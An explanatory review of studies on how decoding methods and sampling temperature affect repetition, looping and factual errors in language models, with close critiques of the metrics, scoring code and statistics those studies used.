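| Decoding method | Repeated sentences | Supported, share of verified sentences | Distinct supported facts per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 16.0% | 41.4% | 20.1 |
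| Greedy decoding | 35.6% | 42.2% | 17.6 |
| Beam search | 38.7% | 64.6% | 20.1 |

Greedy decoding's 8-point advantage over top-k shrank to less than one point, which is too little to rely on with 200 openings. Greedy decoding also produced fewer distinct true facts than top-k. Beam search's advantage, however, grew to 23 points.

In the human judgments, the share of verified sentences that were supported is much lower than in the automatic results, because the checker missed most false statements. The counts of distinct supported facts are higher, at 20.1 per 100 sentences for top-k against 11.1 in the automatic results, because the checker also missed more than half of the true statements. It correctly labelled 46 percent of the sentences that people judged to be supported, but only 6 percent of those they judged to be refuted. In a text with 50 true and 50 false sentences, it would label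 about 23 of the true ones as supported and about 3 of the false ones as refuted, so the supported share would appear to be 23/26, or 88 percent, instead of 50 percent. This example leaves out the checker's wrong verdicts, which were also common, as only 53 percent of its "refuted" labels were correct. The automatic scores are therefore better for ranking the methods than for estimating how often each one is wrong, and even the ranking of greedy decoding over top-k is doubtful.

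The human figures also allow a rough estimate of the number of false claims. For top-k, the 20.1 distinct supported facts per 100 sentences made up about 41 percent of the distinct claims checked, so there were about 49 checked claims, of which about 29 were false. The same calculation gives about 25 false claims for greedy decoding and 11 for beam search. These numbers are approximate because the researchers averaged the percentages over openings. Top-k produced more true and more false claims than greedy decoding, with about the same share of false ones. It produced more than twice as many false claims as beam search and no more true ones.

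### Mild sampling and copied openings

The near tie between greedy decoding and top-k was measured with very cautious sampling. For each method, Massarelli and colleagues used the setting that had produced the most distinct supported facts in trials with their smallest model. These settings were k = 2 for top-k and p = 0.4 for nucleus sampling, far below the usual 0.9 or 0.95. They report that higher values of k or p made the text less accurate.

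Even this small amount of randomness prevented most exact repetition. In the trials with the smallest model, 4.6 of every five sentences were distinct with k = 2, compared with 2.4 with greedy decoding and 2.1 with beam search.

The advantage of beam search is harder to interpret because it copied some of its true statements from the opening. One opening described Princess Margaret as the younger daughter of King George VI, and beam search wrote that sentence again and again. Massarelli and colleagues chose this example because it was repetitive. Counting each fact once removes the later copies, but the first copy still counts as a supported fact.

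Copying does not explain everything. In a randomly chosen example about the gangster Whitey Bulger, beam search added two details that were not in the opening: the FBI had caught him in Santa Monica in 2011, and he had received two life sentences. It then started to repeat itself. The top-k version also mentioned the two life sentences, but it said Bulger was released in 2014 and then found dead in his prison cell. A careful reader could notice that contradiction without looking anything up.

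### Larger models and a wider nucleus

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling at the more usual setting of p = 0.9. The five base models had 126 million to 530 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. The models continued 8,000 true and 8,000 false statements of about ten tokens each, such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath." The statements came from a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia.

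The researchers skipped continuations that contained no checkable facts, such as questions and personal opinions. They scored the rest in two ways:

- The named-entity error is the share of names and similar items in the continuation that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. If a continuation mentions four and the article contains three of them, the error is 25 percent.
- The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that a second model judges to follow from sentences in the article. It is stricter, because a statement that the article neither confirms nor contradicts does not count as factual.

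For repetition, they used the code of Holtzman and colleagues, which looks for phrases repeated at the end of a text. The results for true openings were:

| Parameters | Entity error, nucleus | Entity error, greedy | Entailed, nucleus | Entailed, greedy | Repetition, nucleus | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 0.58% | 59.1% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 2.0% | 14.3% | 0.55% | 45.2% |
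| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 2.9% | 12.9% | 0.24% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 0.11% | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 0.13% | 15.9% |

Larger models made fewer entity errors under both methods, but the gap between the methods stayed at 12 to 15 percentage points. The 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding made fewer entity errors than the 530-billion-parameter model with nucleus sampling. False openings led to more errors overall. With these openings, the largest model had an entity error rate of 40.5 percent with nucleus sampling and 28.0 percent with greedy decoding.

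Lee and colleagues also examined the mistakes that the largest model made under greedy decoding. It named Gayle Forman as the author of the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*, which Nicholas Sparks wrote. Forman writes similar books, so the model had probably mixed up two names that occur in similar contexts. After the false statement that drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer, it generated the same claim about too much red meat, sugar and fat. Greedy decoding therefore produced text that was both repetitive and false.

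### How well the scores track the truth

Lee and colleagues compared their scores with human judgements of 200 continuations. One of the researchers served as an expert and checked every continuation carefully. The expert's verdicts correlated strongly with both scores, at 0.81 for entailment and −0.77 for entity errors (negative because more errors mean less factual text). When the researchers took a majority vote between the expert and two crowdworkers, the correlations weakened to 0.47 and −0.46. They explain that fact-checking is hard and slow, which may account for the crowdworkers' disagreement. However, the stronger correlations come from the judgement of one person who had helped design the test.

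A generated name can be accurate even if it doesn't appear in the article. After a true statement about Michael Jordan's role in making basketball popular, nucleus sampling produced a story about how often people searched for him on Valentine's Day. The names in such a story are unlikely to appear in the article, whether or not the story is true. Greedy decoding instead wrote that the NBA is the most popular basketball league in the world, then repeated the claim. Because sampling strays further from the subject, part of the gap in entity errors may reflect changes of topic rather than false statements.

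The score can also miss falsehoods. With greedy decoding, the largest model repeatedly wrote that *What's Eating Gilbert Grape* "was shot in the town of Endora, Iowa". Endora is the film's fictional setting, so an article about the film can mention it even though the statement is wrong.

Lee and colleagues also report a diversity score, which is the number of distinct 4-grams across ten continuations of the same opening, relative to their total length. The largest model scored 0.90 with nucleus sampling and 0.08 with greedy decoding. But greedy decoding gives the same text every time, as Lee and colleagues point out in the instructions for their scoring code. Ten identical texts cannot score above 0.1, so the low score mostly reflects the lack of variation between runs rather than repetition within each text.

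### Does repetition flatter greedy decoding?

Repetition could lower the entity error without making the model more accurate. Suppose a text contains one true sentence with two correct names and one false sentence with two wrong ones, so its entity error is 50 percent. If the model writes the true sentence four times and every mention counts, only 2 of 10 names are wrong, and the error falls to 20 percent. Writing the false sentence four times instead would raise the error to 80 percent. Repetition therefore lowers the error only if models repeat true sentences more often than false ones.

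Later repetitions could not affect the scores in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, because the test's code checks only the first sentence after the opening. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) noted this in *REAL Sampling*, which used the same test. That first sentence could still be a copy of the opening, which would count as correct if the opening was true, but a copy of a false opening would not follow from the Wikipedia article. With false openings, the largest model's entailment ratio was still higher under greedy decoding (19.9 percent) than under nucleus sampling (7.3 percent), so copying cannot explain that difference.

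The error figures cover only the first sentence, while the repetition figures cover the end of a continuation of up to 150 tokens. Nucleus sampling made the first sentence less accurate and the ending less repetitive. The results do not show how accurate the rest of the text was, or whether looping texts contained more errors than others.

Lee and colleagues tested the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a version of nucleus sampling in which p shrank by 10 percent with each token. Resetting p to 0.9 at the start of each new sentence cut repetition from 30.7 to 10.3 percent, while the entity error rose only from 41.1 to 41.5 percent. However, the code scores only the first sentence, and the reset takes effect from the second, so the entity error could hardly have changed. The result therefore doesn't show that repetition can be reduced with almost no loss of accuracy.

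Chang and colleagues therefore repeated their own comparison with three sentences instead of one. They used base models with about 7 billion parameters, including one from the Pythia family, and found similar overall trends. They were testing an adaptive form of nucleus sampling, which in some cases made slightly fewer entity errors than greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding usually does well on this test.

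The 2019 experiment tests the effect of repetition better because it covers five sentences and counts each fact once. In the automatic results, removing repeated facts reduced greedy decoding's lead over top-k from 8.5 to 7.8 points and beam search's lead from 14.3 to 12.2 points. In the human check, beam search's lead did not shrink. Repetition inflated the number of true sentences, but it explains little of the difference between decoding methods in the share of sentences that were true.

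The two experiments still differ on how much more accurate greedy decoding is. People judged it hardly more accurate than top-k with k = 2, while in the later test it scored clearly higher than nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. The difference in randomness probably explains part of this, since both groups report more errors at more random settings. The automatic scoring may explain another part, because it can penalise a change of topic as well as a false statement.

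### Evidence from newer models

No known study has rerun either experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later study, *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024), tested Llama2-7B and its instruction-tuned chat version. One of its tests, FActScore, splits a generated biography into single claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. The chat version scored 47.8 percent with beam search and 44.1 percent with top-k, and none of the three best methods used random sampling. The gap is much smaller than in 2019, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The chat version also repeated itself far less than the base model under greedy decoding, and its results depended less on the decoding method.

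Other studies support the good results for beam search when a model works from a source text. In *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024), a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters answered questions using retrieved documents. When only answers grounded in the documents counted as correct, its score fell under greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, but not significantly under beam search. Beam search also seems to have copied more of the documents' wording, much as it copied the opening about Princess Margaret. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) still relies on research from 2023 and 2024 for the claim that beam search is more factual than random sampling, and adds that greedy decoding is less consistent with the source than beam search. These findings matter little for chatbots, which have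 largely abandoned beam search.

For chatbots, the more useful comparison is between greedy decoding and sampling, but recent factuality studies do not always include it. For example, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests new decoding methods on instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models against greedy decoding and beam search, but not against ordinary random sampling.

The same setting may also be less random in a newer model. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens each method kept while ten instruction-tuned models wrote long texts. At T = 1, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 kept a median of only two tokens per step. Top-k sampling with k = 2 also keeps two, and in 2019 people found it almost equally accurate to greedy decoding. The gap that Lee and colleagues measured at p = 0.9 may therefore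 be smaller in current chat models. Roush and colleagues found that most sampling methods performed about equally well at this temperature, but their benchmarks cover coding, reasoning, retrieval and writing quality, and don't measure how often freely written claims are true.

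## Asking models to list more facts than they know

The models in the Wikipedia experiments could drift to another subject, which makes it hard to tell a false statement from a change of topic. In a study published at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Ivgi and colleagues gave their models much less room to drift. They asked for lists whose correct answers the researchers already knew, and usually for more items than exist. A model that runs out of correct answers must then repeat itself, make something up or stop.

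### Fallback behaviour and epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when a model has to name the birthplace of someone who doesn't appear in its training data. A model continuing a story is also uncertain about the next word, but only because many words would fit. Ivgi and colleagues rank the fallback behaviours of a model that lacks a fact by complexity. Repetition is the simplest, because it reuses text that already fits the context. Degenerate text comes next, and hallucination is the most complex, because the model has to write something new that sounds right.

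Ivgi and colleagues chose questions that should make a model uncertain and attributed its wrong answers to uncertainty, which they did not measure directly. They note that next-token probabilities may not reflect this uncertainty, since a model that has begun to repeat itself can give the copied tokens high probabilities.

They used four sets of questions:

| Dataset | Size | Example | Correct answers |
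|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaFacts | 95 questions | 25 colours in the Olympic rings | Five |
| QAMPARI | 100 questions | 25 manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami | Listed from Wikipedia, sometimes incompletely |
| FakeQAMPARI | QAMPARI questions with invented names | 25 manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura" | None |
| BioGeneration | 125 people, from very rare to very well known | A biography of Harrison Ford | Checked against Wikipedia |

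Most of the experiments use TriviaFacts. Ivgi and colleagues collected nearly 300 candidate questions and kept those with short, unambiguous answers, a complete answer list and at least some answers that any graduate could give. QAMPARI is less reliable because a correct answer missing from its lists counts as a hallucination. For example, its list for Ikegami leaves out *Spider-Man: The Manga*, which he drew.

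### Scoring a list of 25

The Olympic prompt reads "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by a new line with "1." for the model to continue. The rings have only five colours: blue, yellow, black, green and red. Suppose a model lists these five, adds white and orange, and then repeats these seven colours until item 25. Its list would count as five correct facts, two hallucinations and 18 repetitions.

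Only the first appearance of a fact counts as correct or hallucinated, and every later appearance counts as a repetition. If the model ends its answer early, moves to another topic or abandons the list format, the software records this separately. It also accepts small differences in wording. Ivgi and colleagues checked samples by hand and found the extraction and scoring correct in more than 95 percent of cases.

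In one published example, a model was asked to list 25 planets in the solar system. It listed the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which count as five hallucinations. The other 12 items repeat Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno in varying order. After item 25, the model repeated the whole list without end.

All five "hallucinations" in this list are real objects that astronomers once classed as planets. The label therefore covers real objects that don't belong on the list as well as invented ones. The order of the 12 repetitions keeps changing, so they do not form a loop in the strict sense. A lower repetition count in this study can mean that a model looped less or that it returned to earlier items less often.

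Biographies are harder to score, because the rule about first appearances works much better for short list items than for sentences. Ivgi and colleagues scored them with FActScore, which checks a text claim by claim. In a Llama 3 8B biography of the actress Elsa Pataky printed in their paper, FActScore labelled "The Orphanage is a film" as correct the first time and as a hallucination the second. It also twice counted as correct the claim that Pataky had appeared in a number of films, because the wording differed slightly.

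### Larger models invent more and repeat less

Ivgi and colleagues ran most tests with greedy decoding. They used eight sizes of Pythia, which were all trained on the same text and so allow the cleanest comparison, along with models from the OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They left out Llama 2 13B because its output was so poor that they suspected a faulty upload.

On the trivia questions, larger Pythia models listed more correct facts, repeated fewer facts and hallucinated more. The trend was the same for OLMo and Llama 2, and on the QAMPARI questions. In biographies, larger Pythia models made more claims, and a larger share of those claims were false, for people at every level of fame.

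Longer training had a similar effect. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens of training text, but with more training it produced more correct facts and more hallucinations. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, also had this effect on most models. The change was modest for Dolly, a tuned version of Pythia, and larger for OLMo and Llama, whose developers had tuned them more thoroughly.

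The questions in FakeQAMPARI ask about unknown people, so they have no correct answers. Hallucinations made up about 15 percent of the answers from models with fewer than one billion parameters and more than 30 percent from larger models, which gave a smaller share of repetitions. None of the models pointed out that the person was unknown.

Newer models do not follow this size pattern reliably. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports how often 35 models made up answers to questions about things that do not exist. With 32,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 did so for 40 percent of these questions at 8 billion parameters, 50 percent at 70 billion and 27 percent at 405 billion. GLM models had low rates at every size tested. The study concludes that a model's family matters more than its size. It used questions about documents instead of long lists, so it does not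 refute the older result, but it shows that larger models do not always invent more.

The original ordering has nevertheless become a standard reference. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cites the 2024 experiments as evidence that repetition is the simplest fallback once a model's knowledge runs out. Mahaut and Franzon also cite the experiments, to say that smaller models fall back on repetition more often. But they found that identical loops can arise in different ways, so some loops may not be a response to missing knowledge.

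### The order within a single list

The same order appears within single answers. Ivgi and colleagues labelled the 25 entries in each of the 95 trivia lists. In almost every list, the model gave its correct facts first, then hallucinations, then repetitions. The researchers also looked for passages copied word for word from the training text, another fault reported in language models, and found only short, common phrases.

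Part of this order follows from the scoring, because the first item cannot be a repetition and correct facts cannot continue after they run out. Hallucinations usually came before repetitions, which is more informative because a model could instead have returned to its first item as soon as it ran out of correct ones. In one printed list of sleep phases, the model did something close to this, cycling through the same five entries up to item 25.

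There are also exceptions at the start of lists. When asked for halogens, a group of chemical elements, a model began with caesium and neon, which are not halogens. It then gave fluorine, bromine and iodine, then two more non-halogens, sulphur and phosphorus, before the halogen chlorine.

To test the order statistically, Ivgi and colleagues defined a ShiftScore. They gave each repetition the number 1, each hallucination 2 and each correct fact 3, and then compared every item's number f with that of the next item:

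ShiftScore = (number of neighbouring pairs with fᵢ₊₁ ≥ fᵢ) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of items. The printed inequality conflicts with the numbering. In the expected order, the numbers fall from 3 to 2 to 1, so the formula penalises the two steps that the theory predicts. The planets list has 24 neighbouring pairs, and the number falls in two of them, so the list scores 22/24, or 0.92. The same list in reverse, with the repetitions first and the planets last, scores 24/24. The intended inequality was presumably fᵢ₊₁ ≤ fᵢ, which swaps the two scores.

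Reversing the inequality sign fixes only part of the problem, because the score still mostly detects whether equal labels are grouped together and reveals little about which kind of item came first. Randomly shuffling the 25 labels of the planets list gives an average score of about 0.67 with either inequality. The expected order and its exact opposite both score far above that, because both keep equal labels together.

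Ivgi and colleagues compared the real scores with those of random shuffles, using a Mann–Whitney U test. For each of the 14 base models, on QAMPARI and on the trivia questions with greedy decoding and at T = 0.5, the probability of such a difference by chance was below one in 100 million. The U statistic counts how often values from one group exceed values from the other, so it can never be negative. The positive values that Ivgi and colleagues point out therefore don't show the direction of the difference, and the evidence for the order comes from the coloured rows instead.

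Degenerate text is hard to count in a list, so Ivgi and colleagues measured it in biographies by dividing the number of different tokens by the total number of tokens. Wikipedia texts of up to 512 tokens almost always scored above 0.6. The weaker models' scores fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and Llama 3 8B's score fell more slowly but kept falling. In the Pataky biography, the model first restated earlier claims in new words and later copied whole sentences. The text became gradually more repetitive, but these results do not show that every model passes through a separate stage of degenerate text before it loops.

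### Adding randomness

To test random sampling, Ivgi and colleagues reused the trivia questions, again asking for 25 answers. They had Pythia-12B complete each prompt five times at several temperatures and averaged the results. As the temperature rose, the model repeated fewer facts, hallucinated more, and listed fewer correct facts.

The Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters shifted from repetitions to hallucinations in the same way. So did all three models when the researchers used nucleus sampling and raised p. The paper still lists nucleus sampling among the methods left for future work, so the researchers seem to have regarded these tests as a supplement. They did not test top-k sampling or repetition penalties.

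Ivgi and colleagues also sampled from a wider range of models at T = 0.5, again with five completions per question. Larger models still hallucinated more and repeated less than smaller ones, so the effect of size is not limited to greedy decoding. The evidence on the effect of increasing randomness comes from three base models of one family.

Random sampling reduces repetition, as expected, because a random draw can break a loop at any token. What the model writes next depends on the task, and here it often has no true facts left to list.

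### The problem with 25 slots

Each list has 25 places, and each place holds a correct fact, a hallucination or a repetition, or stays empty because the list has ended. If a model repeats itself less and the list does not end earlier, it must list more correct facts or more hallucinations. No TriviaFacts question has more than 15 correct answers, so at least ten places in each list cannot hold a new correct fact. For the question about the Olympic rings, 20 places cannot.

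The following invented scores for the Olympic prompt show why this matters:

| Output | Correct | Hallucinated | Repeated | False share of distinct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5 | 3 | 17 | 38% |
| Sampling, no loss of recall | 5 | 10 | 10 | 67% |
| Sampling, some loss of recall | 4 | 11 | 10 | 73% |

In the second row, sampling's only effect is to break up the repetition after the fifth colour. Every further new colour is bound to be wrong, so hallucinations more than triple even though the model is no worse at naming the colours. Measuring the share of false facts instead of their number does not help, because the share rises for the same reason. A study with this design would find that sampling increases hallucinations even if the model recalled every fact it knew just as well.

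The third row is missing a correct colour that appears in the second. The fixed number of places cannot explain this loss, because breaking a loop early leaves, if anything, more room for a correct answer the model has not yet given. The fall in correct facts for Pythia-12B is therefore better evidence against sampling than the rise in hallucinations, although some facts may be missing because lists ended early. Ivgi and colleagues have published the lists their models generated, so other researchers could check where the correct facts were lost.

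The Olympic prompt also may not test a lack of knowledge. A model may know all five colours and still have 20 lines to fill. It then struggles on line six because the request wrongly assumes that there are more colours. An obscure manga artist, by contrast, may have drawn many works that the model cannot recall.

Ivgi and colleagues defend this design by noting that people often ask for facts a model cannot supply. The event may have happened after the model was trained, the records may be private, or the question may assume something false. The result is relevant to such requests, but it cannot show how much sampling changes an ordinary answer, where the model can stop when it runs out of facts.

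### Removing the number

Ivgi and colleagues partly addressed this objection by dropping the number from the trivia prompts. The Olympic prompt became "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:" instead of specifying 25 colours. The same trends appeared as models grew, with larger models still hallucinating more than smaller ones. The larger models hardly ever changed the topic or declined to continue, so they added false items even when the prompt didn't ask for a particular number.

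This run doesn't address the question about decoding, because Ivgi and colleagues report how the results changed with model size but not what happens at different temperatures. The most direct test of the trade-off would be to make an open-ended request at several temperatures, which they don't report.

The new prompt was also less open than it seems, because it still ended with "1.", which starts a numbered list. And base models rarely end a text, because they are trained on sequences of a fixed length. They keep writing until they reach the token limit, so a model with nothing left to list must repeat itself, invent something or change the subject.

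More recent evidence suggests that requiring an answer can make models much more likely to invent one. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models questions that the supplied material could not answer, changing only the required format. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies. When GPT-5.5 could answer in ordinary text, it reported that there was no reply data in 98 percent of attempts. When it had to fill in a field for the mood of the replies, it invented an answer in all 40 attempts.

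Making fields required raised the fabrication rate to 100 percent in ten of the thirteen models. Adding "insufficient evidence" as an option helped only the most advanced models, and none of the nine with publicly available weights used it. Usman also restricted five of these open models to valid entries and made sure that the decoding method could produce "insufficient evidence". On the three fields where most of the fabrication occurred, the five models never gave that answer in 203 trials.

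This preprint by a single researcher studies the format of the answer rather than the temperature, but it shows that a forced answer can badly misrepresent what a model would write if it were free to decline. A prompt that introduces a list of 25 colours puts similar pressure on the model, so the number of hallucinations may depend as much on the prompt as on the decoding method.

### Giving the model permission to stop

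If models invent items because they are asked for more, explicitly allowing them to stop should reduce the inventions. To test this, Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so for them the researchers put three finished lists before the question. Each list was introduced as having 25 items but ended after the last true answer. The list of Mars's moons, for example, stopped after Phobos and Deimos, and a new list began.

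The examples made Pythia and OLMo only slightly more likely to stop. Llama 2 often moved on to another list, as in the examples, and Llama 3 did so even more often. The share of hallucinated facts still grew with model size. Pythia-410M seemed to do surprisingly well because the software counted its loops as decisions to stop. It usually wrote five items, often including repetitions, and then repeated the whole list without end.

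Given the direct instruction, some instruction-tuned models ended their lists a little earlier, while others filled in even more items and so hallucinated more.

Llama 3 70B was the main exception in the earlier comparison between base and instruction-tuned models. Its instruction-tuned version produced fewer correct facts, fewer hallucinations and fewer repetitions than the base version because it often ended the list early or changed the topic. The facts it gave were no more reliable, since the share of hallucinations among them stayed about the same or rose slightly.

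Ivgi and colleagues conclude that fallback behaviours are inherent in current pretrained models and emerge "unavoidably" under uncertainty. Given the exception, this is too strong a claim about all language models. If Kalai, Nachum and colleagues are right that training and testing reward guessing, a model fills the list because it was rarely rewarded for leaving a line blank, and different training could change this. Ivgi and colleagues themselves write that further training on human preferences might eventually teach models not to hallucinate on request, and that commercial products may behave differently because they add layers of verification around the model.

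## Temperature tests on instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Most of the evidence that random sampling causes more false statements comes from base models, and some of it comes from prompts that ask for more facts than exist. Most people use instruction-tuned or reasoning models. Instruction-tuned models can stop after a short answer or respond "I don't know." Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested both kinds at several temperatures. A higher temperature still reduces loops in these models, but the share of false answers usually changes little between T = 0 and T = 1, and it does not always rise.

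### Loops in answers about long documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, by JV Roig of the company Kamiwaza AI, reports one of the largest temperature tests. Roig gave 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a collection of documents and asked questions about them. The collections were about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens long. Roig tested all 35 models on the shortest, 26 on the middle length and 11 on the longest. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs per setting.

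Roig filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents. A program could therefore check every answer against the database, and the answers should not have appeared in the models' training text.

To find loops, Roig counted the answers that reached the maximum length. This is a proxy that also counts very long answers without repetition and misses answers that repeat a sentence a few times and then stop. But the questions had specific answers, so a response that never ended had failed whether or not it looped.

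With 32,000 tokens of documents, almost no model had this problem. It became more common with longer documents, and these were some of the worst cases:

| Model | Document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 200,000 | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 128,000 | 5.07% | 4.02% | 2.21% | 0.33% |
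| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

In eight of Roig's ten cases, the share of answers that reached the length limit fell with every increase in temperature, and in the other two it never exceeded 2 percent. Roig stresses the ratios, such as the 48-fold difference for GLM 4.7, but this model reached the limit in only about one answer in 39 even at T = 0. Llama 3.1 8B had a smaller ratio but improved more, from one answer in seven to one in fifty. Temperature helped Qwen3 4B much less, and the model still failed to finish 8 percent of its answers at T = 1.

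Low rates can still matter to a busy service. GLM 4.7 reached the limit in 0.29 percent of its answers at 128,000 tokens and T = 0. Roig calculates that this would cause about 640 failures a month if 1,000 users each asked ten questions a day.

These figures are far below the 74 percent of GPT-2 passages that ended in a loop under greedy decoding. However, GPT-2 was continuing open-ended texts, while Roig's models could stop as soon as they had answered. More random sampling reduced looping in both cases, so this part of the trade-off clearly still holds after instruction tuning.

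### Questions about things that do not exist

Some of Roig's questions asked about something that appeared in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document left out. A model should point out that these questions can't be answered from the documents. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions for which the model invents a specific answer instead.

Roig compared the four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The fabrication rate was lowest at T = 0 in 42 combinations and at one of the three higher temperatures in the other 48. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models and that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination.

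The count does not support this conclusion, because it compares T = 0 with three other settings combined. If four equally fast runners race 90 times, each should win 22 or 23 races. A runner who wins 42 is probably faster than the others, even if the other three win the remaining 48.

One in four is only a rough baseline, however, because chance affects the settings unequally. The eight runs at T = 0 produce nearly the same answers, so averaging them removes little of the chance variation. Runs at higher temperatures differ more, so their average is steadier. A less steady average is more often the lowest or highest. If the eight runs at T = 0 counted as one, T = 0 would have the lowest rate in about 35 of 90 combinations (39 percent) even if temperature had no effect.

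Greedy runs differ slightly in practice. On two servers of the same type, Qwen3 235B had fabrication rates of 24.0 and 21.6 percent at T = 0. Chance alone should therefore give T = 0 between 23 and 35 wins, but it had 42, which if anything favours T = 0. The evidence is weak, though, because the 90 combinations include the same models several times and the count doesn't reflect how large each difference was. A direct comparison of T = 0 with T = 1 would be more informative.

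The differences in fabrication rate between temperatures seem to have been small. For each model at 32,000 tokens, Roig reports the rate at the setting with the best overall accuracy and the lowest rate at any setting. The lowest rate was at most 3.5 percentage points below the other, even though it could also come from different hardware, and the two were identical for 14 of the 35 models. The gap between a model's best and worst temperatures may have been wider. For DeepSeek V3.1 on one type of hardware, the rate rose from 6.35 to 8.43 percent as the temperature increased.

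Fabrication rates differed far more between models than between temperature settings. At 32,000 tokens, with each model at its best setting, the rate ranged from 1.19 percent for GLM 4.5 to 78.27 percent for Granite 4.0 H Tiny, with a median of about 25 percent. Document length also mattered. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7 percent at 32,000 tokens to 70 percent at 200,000.

A model that finds facts accurately may still fabricate an answer when the fact is missing. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 91 percent of the questions about single documents correctly. On the questions without an answer, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one 3 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 50 percent of the time. Roig suspects that the developers of the better models trained them specifically not to fabricate. That is plausible, but the test did not examine the models' training.

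T = 0 did better on overall accuracy, scoring best in 54 of the 90 combinations, more than expected under either yardstick. The median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points at 32,000 tokens. Roig later calls these 2 points the advantage of T = 0. This overstates the advantage, because T = 0 was not always the best setting and the alternative need not be the worst one.

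Roig also developed the test method, and acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the results with a different method. All the questions were in English. According to the paper, generative AI produced all the tables from the raw data, and the researchers then reviewed them. Roig has promised to release the models' answers, which would let others compare the temperatures directly.

### Loops in reasoning models

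Reasoning models write much longer texts, so they have more chances to get stuck in a loop. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models for looping on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

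Under greedy decoding, all nine models looped:

| Model | Share of answers with a loop at T = 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ, 32B | 4% |

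The strict rule avoids false alarms. When Pipis and colleagues loosened the rule to runs of 10 tokens that appeared at least 10 times, the rate for the smallest OpenThinker3 model rose from 30 to 84 percent. They read the newly flagged answers and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same expression. Changing the run length to 20 or 40 tokens hardly affected the results.

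Both OpenThinker3 models learned from texts written by QwQ-32B. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the difference between 30 and 4 percent suggests that the student learned them imperfectly. Within each family, smaller models also looped more. Size explains only part of the looping, though, because the largest DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model looped nine times as often as QwQ-32B with about as many parameters.

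Harder problems caused more loops in most models. From each set of 15 contest problems, Pipis and colleagues classed the five that a model solved most often at T = 0.8 as easy and the five it solved least often as hard. At T = 0, the smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 51 percent of its answers to the hard problems and 13 percent of those to the easy ones. This fits their proposition that greedy decoding favours an easy repetition when the next useful step is hard to learn.

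The two Phi-4 models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often found the solution, began to present it and then got stuck repeating that they would give the answer in plain text. They reached this point more often on easy problems. A loop can therefore also start after a model has found the solution, although Pipis and colleagues consider their explanation of the pattern preliminary.

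They also tested the OpenThinker3 and Qwen models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Again, smaller models looped more than larger ones, and students looped more than their teacher, so the pattern is not limited to mathematics.

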